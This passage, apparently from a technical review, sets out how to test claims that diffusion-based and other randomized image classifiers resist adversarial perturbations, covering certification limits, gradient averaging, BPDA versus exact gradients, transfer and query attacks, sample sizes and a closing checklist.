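The certification program may overestimate $p_A$ and report too large a radius. Chen's group capped the probability of this error at 0.1% per image, so the expected number of wrong certificates among 512 images is at most about 0.5. That is negligible compared with the sampling error of about two percentage points. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this error rate is too high for security-critical uses, and favours networks with deterministic guarantees.

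The program may get a different majority from $g$ when it labels an attacked image. Suppose $p_A$ is exactly 98.65% and $\sigma = 0.25$, so the certified radius is 0.55. In the worst case, a change of length 0.54 reduces the share of correct votes to about 52%. The label of $g$ stays the same, but a program that takes only 100 votes would get a majority for the wrong label about 30% of the time. Cohen's group avoid most such errors by letting the program abstain when the vote is close, although an attacker can then make it abstain.

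The smoothing theorem also holds when the base classifier $f$ is random, so a noised diffusion classifier can estimate its losses from a few draws and still have a valid certificate.

The slope limit applies to the exact average over noise, but the diffusion classifier that Chen's group attacked used a single draw at each noise level. With those draws fixed, its loss is an ordinary network function whose slope has no such limit. Applying the proof to a running program would require bounding the sampling error in the losses at both the original and the attacked image. The proof also doesn't cover the image adjustment in the Robust Diffusion Classifier, so that classifier's 75.67% result is not certified.

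### Could the score-based classifier get a certificate?

The slope limit does not apply to the score-based classifier, because its ODE starts at the image and does not average over Gaussian noise. Dequantisation adds uniform noise, but only over a range of 1/256. If an attacker changes a colour value by more than that, the old and new ranges no longer overlap, so averaging over this noise gives no limit. The log-likelihoods are also unbounded, unlike the clipped errors in the diffusion classifier.

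One could instead try to limit the slope of the ODE's velocity. If the velocity's Lipschitz constant is $K(t)$, two paths that start a distance $\delta$ apart can end up as far apart as

$$\delta\,\exp\left(\int_0^T K(t)\,dt\right).$$

This factor can be very large, and the divergence term would need a separate limit on the network's second derivatives. In any case, Zimmermann and colleagues attacked images that the original classifier had labelled correctly, and within a distance of 0.5 of each one they found an image that it mislabelled, so no valid certificate for that classifier could reach a radius of 0.5 on those images.

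*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that smoothing, by contrast, works for any classifier without modification. Smoothing would produce a new classifier that votes over noisy copies of the input, so a certificate for that classifier would not contradict the original's zero robust accuracy.

The ODE could also account for the added noise. Song and colleagues showed that it has the same distribution as the diffusion process at every noise level. One could therefore rescale a noisy copy, start the ODE at the matching time $t$ instead of at zero, and compute $\log p_t(x|y)$, the log density of images with that much noise. This would be the ODE version of a noised diffusion classifier.

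Certifying a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$ would require the classifier to label at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly. Zimmermann's group did not report such a test. Labelling 10,000 noisy copies of one image would take about 44 hours at the 15.78 seconds per image that Chen's group listed for the score-based classifier.

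## What must a convincing robustness test specify and include?

The certificates for diffusion classifiers only cover perturbations much smaller than 8/255, so any claim of robustness at that limit depends on attacks having failed. Attacks on these classifiers are also hard to run, because the classifiers are slow, most of them make random choices, and computing their exact gradients takes a lot of memory. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness testing, concludes that no single procedure yet handles gradient masking in deterministic models, random models and newer kinds of system, which leaves testers to put one together themselves.

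### Writing down the claim

A testable claim might be: "At least 60% of CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct label under every change of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker knows the weights and the distribution of the random draws, but not the draws themselves, and submits each altered image once."

Changing any part of the threat model can change the result. Attacks changed far fewer of DiffPure's labels under the usual ℓ2 limit than under the usual ℓ∞ limit, and a similar purifier lost more than half of its robust accuracy when Liu and Wei revealed the random seeds to the attacker. A robustness claim can also concern a weaker attacker, such as the one defined in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), who has full access to a similar system but no access to the target, not even to its outputs. Robustness to that attacker may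 be useful in practice, but it doesn't establish white-box robustness.

For a random classifier, the claim also has to say how often the attacker may submit the same image and whether one wrong label counts as a failure. Suppose a classifier mislabels a certain clean image on 5% of its runs. The chance of at least one wrong label in $k$ independent runs is $1-0.95^k$:

| Submissions | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
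|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% |

After 100 submissions, the classifier has almost certainly misclassified the image at least once, even though nobody has altered it. If one error is enough to count as a successful attack, one error must also count as a failure when measuring clean accuracy. Otherwise, the attack's success rate will include errors caused by the classifier's own randomness.

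The alternative is to run the classifier many times and take the majority label. With 50 runs, the majority label for the clean image above is practically never wrong. For an altered image that gets a wrong label on 60% of runs, the majority label is wrong about 90% of the time, whereas a single run would miss the error 40% of the time.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured how the number of runs per image affects DiffPure's robust accuracy. In three trials on the same 60 images, a single run per image gave 48%, 57% and 58%, while averaging the output over 50 runs narrowed the range to between 55% and 58%. Averaging can also raise the accuracy. In an ℓ2 attack on 510 images, it was 70.00% with one run and 77.65% with 50, because averaging corrects occasional errors on images that most runs label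 correctly.

Careless counting can make a defence look worse than it is as well as better. An attack that stops at the first wrong label is especially unreliable. If it takes 100 steps and submits the image after each one, the defence has 100 chances to make a random error. Du and colleagues therefore save the altered images and run the defence on them again. When they did this with DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, they measured a robust accuracy of 61.57%, whereas DiffAttack's developers had reported 46.88%. The two tests probably used different images, which may explain part of the gap.

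### Which attacks to run, and in what order

The first test uses random noise because it requires no gradients. The tester submits each clean image many times, then tries many random changes of the full permitted size. If the random changes cause no more errors than resubmitting the clean image, those errors come from the classifier's own randomness, as most did with the deep Bayes classifier. Passing this test is only weak evidence of robustness, since random changes mostly cancel out in high dimensions.

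The next attack is plain PGD through the whole classifier, using a gradient checked against finite differences. Tramèr and colleagues recommend staying as close as possible to simple gradient ascent, because a simple attack's failures are easier to diagnose. Limited memory no longer justifies leaving out part of the computation, since checkpointing can reduce memory use. Du's group used it to attack an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps, while checkpointing kept memory constant and about doubled the time. The gradients from the two methods agreed to within about one part in a million.

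PGD also needs a suitable loss. Tramèr's group call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found published evaluations in which even a perfect optimiser could have failed because the loss was inconsistent. For a generative classifier, lowering the image's likelihood under the true label is an obvious but inconsistent choice. Adding noise to a photograph of a horse might lower its log-likelihood as a horse by 1,000 bits and as a ship by 1,010, so the classifier would favour horse over ship by 10 bits more than before. The difference $\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{true}}$ between the two log-likelihoods is consistent, because it is positive exactly when the wrong label beats the true one.

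An attack can work even better if its loss targets the term that decides the label. In the deep Bayes classifier, only one of four terms distinguished the labels, and attacking that term alone was enough. For a diffusion classifier, a tester could record the difference in denoising error between the true label and its closest rival at every noise level, then concentrate the attack on the levels where the difference is largest. The altered image must still fool the complete classifier.

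If the classifier is random, the attacker also has to average gradients, and the right number of draws depends on how noisy they are. Chen and colleagues, who built the Robust Diffusion Classifier, computed the gradient ten times for each of 100 images and averaged the cosine similarity $\rho$ between pairs. If the errors of different draws are independent, the average of $n$ gradients has a cosine similarity of

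$$\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

with the gradient that infinitely many draws would give. For their plain diffusion classifier, $\rho$ was about 0.98, so even one draw reaches 0.99. With $\rho=0.05$, one draw reaches only 0.22, 20 draws reach 0.72 and 100 draws reach 0.92. Measuring $\rho$ takes a few minutes of computation for a fast model, and is a better guide than copying the customary 20 draws. It should also be measured on partly altered images, since the gradients there may be noisier.

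BPDA, the approximate backward pass, belongs after the exact gradient and should replace it only where a step has no usable derivative. Du and colleagues compared the two on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 20 gradients per step and 50 evaluation runs per image:

| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Purifier with discrete diffusion steps | 76.47% | 35.48% |
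| Energy-based purifier | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The energy-based purifier comes from *Stochastic Security*, which reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA. Du's group gave it a smoother activation function to make exact gradients possible, so the 6.08% strictly applies to a modified version. The modification can explain only a few percentage points of the difference, since BPDA gave similar results for both versions. A successful BPDA attack does show that an image is vulnerable, but high accuracy under BPDA is very weak evidence of robustness.

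AutoAttack is a useful check on the tester's own tuning, because it adjusts its step sizes during the run and leaves few settings to choose. Jiang and colleagues could run it unchanged on their energy-based classifier, but a randomized classifier needs AutoAttack-rand, a version that averages gradients. Both versions depend on the gradients they receive, so a paper that reports "accuracy under AutoAttack" should also state how those gradients were computed. Chen's group, for example, used BPDA gradients when they attacked the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

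### Attacks that do without the target's gradients

Query attacks help when gradients are useless, as with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that Tramèr's group discuss. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is almost no help in predicting the output at nearby points.

Query attacks quickly become impractical against slow classifiers. Square Attack, the query attack in AutoAttack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image. At the 15.78 seconds per query that Chen's group list for the score-based classifier, the full 5,000 would take about 22 hours. A shorter attack is feasible, but its failure would be weak evidence of robustness. If the classifier is random, the noise in its outputs also makes it harder to see whether a change to the image helped the attack.

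In a transfer attack, the tester computes the altered images on a different model, the surrogate, and submits them to the target. Any image that fools the target counts as much as one from a direct attack. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the surrogate works very differently from the target, so a failed transfer from an ordinary network cannot support a claim of white-box robustness.

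Wang and colleagues show that attacks computed on a related surrogate can often succeed. They computed altered images through one fast diffusion purifier and tested them on eight other purifiers, including simple filters, image compression and several diffusion models. Even with perturbations limited to 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers passed their output to the same classifier, so the attacker knew half of each system. But the shared classifier alone does not explain the success, because attacks computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion purifiers.

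They also recommend two controls. The perturbation limit should be small, because at 16/255 the distortion itself can cause errors in many models, whether or not those models share a weakness. The test should include only images that every system labels correctly before the attack.

A diffusion classifier would be a natural surrogate for the score-based classifier. It uses the same kind of denoising network to compare labels, but an attacker can differentiate it without solving an ODE.

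### Signs that the gradients mislead

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described most of the following warning signs in 2018:

- Accuracy stays well above chance at a huge limit. On CIFAR-10, it should fall to about 10% by 128/255, where every photograph can become the same grey square.
- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack could have taken the same step and stopped, so it should do at least as well.
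- A query attack, a transfer attack or random noise beats white-box PGD, which has more information than any of them.
- More steps, restarts or gradient draws keep lowering the accuracy. This may only mean that the attack has not finished, but the reported figure is then too high.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) shows why these signs matter. It presents a classifier built from artificial oscillators that pull their neighbours into step. The oscillators start in random states, and training involves no adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 86.81% of clean images correctly, and 76.63% under AutoAttack-rand with perturbations of up to 8/255. The paper reports 71.29% for DiffPure, the best earlier random defence in its comparison, which is 5.34 points lower.

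Habibi and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, with images they had computed on an undefended ResNet-50. It left only 70.59% of the labels correct. An attack that knew nothing about the oscillators therefore did six points better than one that could differentiate through them, a much larger gap than the 0.76-point spread among their five trained copies. Since the transferred images respect the same limit, robust accuracy can be no higher than about 71%, and the lead over DiffPure disappears. (The 71.29% was itself an overestimate, as later attacks on DiffPure showed.)

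The group acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figure further, but two of their other checks are less reassuring than they look. Square Attack left 81.81% of the labels correct, and they read its failure to beat AutoAttack-rand as a sign that the gradients are informative. But Square Attack may have been too weak, as in the tests of the deep Bayes classifier. They also raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100, which lowered accuracy from 79.80% to 76.10%. The last doubling accounted for only 0.41 points of that drop, so the curve had nearly flattened, yet accuracy was still more than five points above the transfer result. A flat curve therefore shows only that an attack has stopped improving, possibly far from the worst case.

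### How many images?

If an attack leaves a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images correctly labelled, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The formula breaks down at zero, where one can use the upper limit $1-0.05^{1/n}$ instead. The table gives the margins in percentage points for the samples used by Zimmermann and colleagues (216 images) and Chen's group (512), and for the full CIFAR-10 test set:

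| Measured robust accuracy | 216 images | 512 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | at most 1.4% | at most 0.6% | at most 0.03% |
| 10% | ±4.0 | ±2.6 | ±0.6 |
| 50% | ±6.7 | ±4.3 | ±1.0 |
| 75% | ±5.8 | ±3.8 | ±0.8 |

A few hundred images are enough to show that a classifier fails completely, but using so few to rank two classifiers that differ by three points requires comparing their results image by image. Publishing the result for each image makes that comparison possible.

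The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. It describes accuracy under one particular attack, and the true robust accuracy could be far below it. For the Joint Energy Model, for example, Chen's group measured a robust accuracy of 8.20% on 512 images, with an interval of about 6% to 11%, while Jiang's group reported 4.28%, also under AutoAttack. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, so the two tests probably used different attack settings or different trained networks.

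### Spending a fixed computing budget

The number of gradients an attack must compute is roughly the number of images times the number of steps times the number of draws per step. Du's group used 510 images, 100 steps and 20 draws, or about a million gradients through the entire purifier. The 50 evaluation runs per image add only 25,500 forward passes. For the energy-based purifier, re-running a saved image took 27 seconds, while a standard evaluation took 13 minutes.

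A tester with a tenth of that budget would do better to attack 51 images at full strength than all 510 with ten steps each. With 51 images and a robust accuracy of 45%, the margin of error is about 14 points in either direction, which is large but known. A ten-step attack always overstates robustness by an unknown amount, and weak attacks on purifiers have been off by 20 to 50 points.

A sensible plan starts with a pilot on about 50 random images. The tester doubles the number of steps, then the number of draws, until the accuracy stops falling, before moving to a larger sample. If the attack succeeds on every pilot image, at most about 6% of all test images could withstand it, and there is little reason to continue. The larger test should start with the attacks that need the least compute, so that the more demanding ones can skip the images already broken. If the classifier is random, repeated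 runs should confirm each success before an image is skipped.

### Changes that a norm does not cover

A classifier can be robust within a norm limit and still fail on small changes of another kind. The StAdv attack, for example, bends the image slightly, using gradients to optimise a small displacement for every position and interpolation to fill in the new colours. Such changes easily exceed the usual limits. Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white by half a pixel changes 96 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5 each. This change has an ℓ2 length of 4.9, almost ten times the usual limit, although a person would hardly notice it.

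Chen and colleagues ran the StAdv attack for 100 steps with a bound of 0.05. It reduced the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks to between 3% and 5%, and that of DiffPure to 13%. The diffusion classifier scored 93.55%, the same as its clean accuracy. The robust version classified two fewer of the 512 images correctly than it did without the attack.

This could be real robustness, since a slightly warped horse is still a plausible picture of a horse. But most of the same diffusion classifier's labels change under attack at 8/255, so StAdv's complete failure may also mean that the attack did not work properly on this model. Increasing the bound until the labels change would help settle this. If the labels stayed the same even after the pictures became unrecognisable, the attack would be at fault.

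An attacker can also use a diffusion model to create the images. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, call their method ScoreAG. It starts from noise and denoises it step by step, following the direction

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t|y) + s_x \nabla\log p(x^*|x_t) + s_y\nabla \log p\left(f(\hat x_0)=\tilde y\,|\,x_t\right).$$

The first term is the score for the true class $y$, which keeps the picture a plausible member of that class. The second pulls the picture towards an existing photograph $x^*$. The third pushes the classifier $f$ towards a wrong label $\tilde y$, using $\hat x_0$, a quick estimate of the finished image. The constants $s_x$ and $s_y$ set the strength of the second and third terms. Leaving out the second term produces an entirely new picture.

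In one example, ScoreAG changed a classifier's label for a photograph from "tiger shark" to "hammer shark" by removing a small fish from the scene. The largest change to a colour value was 188/255, far above any usual limit, but the picture still showed a tiger shark.

Without a norm limit, a test needs another way to ensure that the true label has stayed the same. ScoreAG relies on the diffusion model for this, and Kollovieh and colleagues also ran a human study. If the classifier being tested uses the same diffusion model as the attack, the attack's first term pulls the image towards pictures to which the classifier assigns high likelihood under the true label. This makes misclassification less likely, so the tester should generate the images with a separately trained model.

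A robustness test should not average results across different kinds of perturbation, because an attacker will choose the kind that works. One adversarially trained network in the comparison by Chen's group scored 70.90% under ℓ∞, 69.73% under ℓ2 and 2.93% under StAdv. Its average is 47.85%, but at most 2.93% of the images withstood all three attacks. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, and reports that their worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

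### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack refutes a claim of robustness no matter how the attacker found it, but a failed attack does not prove the claim. A failure adds more confidence if the attack was likely to succeed against a fragile classifier.

Suppose a reader thinks that a defence has an even chance of being robust. If an attack would expose a fragile defence 95% of the time and it fails, the probability of robustness rises to

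$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.05}\approx 95\%.$$

If an attack would expose a fragile defence only 30% of the time, its failure raises the probability that the defence is robust from 50% to just 59%. Three such attacks would raise it to 74% if they failed independently. If all three follow the same wrong gradient, the second and third add almost nothing, so a long list of failed attacks can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

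A tester can estimate an attack's strength by trying it on a similar classifier known to be fragile. For likelihood classifiers, the original score-based classifier would work well. For diffusion classifiers, the tester could use the version that Chen's group trained with the cross-entropy loss, which makes the same kind of random draws and got every label wrong under attack. If the attack also fails on the fragile classifier, its failure on the new defence is not evidence of robustness.

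Including an adaptive attack does not by itself make a robustness test convincing. Tramèr and colleagues note that almost no defence papers included one in 2017 and nearly all did by 2020, yet they still broke all thirteen defences they examined using well-known techniques. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends adding certified lower bounds on robustness when testing randomised defences, because failed attacks on them give only loose upper bounds.

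### A checklist

1. State the norm, the limit, what the attacker knows (including the random seeds) and how many submissions are allowed.
2. Decide what counts as an error in a random classifier, and apply the same rule to clean images.
3. Check the gradient against finite differences, and differentiate through the whole classifier wherever possible.
4. Use a loss that is high only when the label is close to changing or already wrong.
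5. Measure how noisy the gradients are, and average enough of them.
6. Increase the steps, draws and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and raise the limit until accuracy reaches chance.
7. Add AutoAttack, a transfer attack from a related model and, if affordable, a query attack. Count an image as robust only if it survives everything.
8. Try the attack on a similar classifier that is known to be fragile.
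9. Test at least one kind of change that the norm does not cover.
10. Report the sample size and confidence interval, and publish the code and the altered images.
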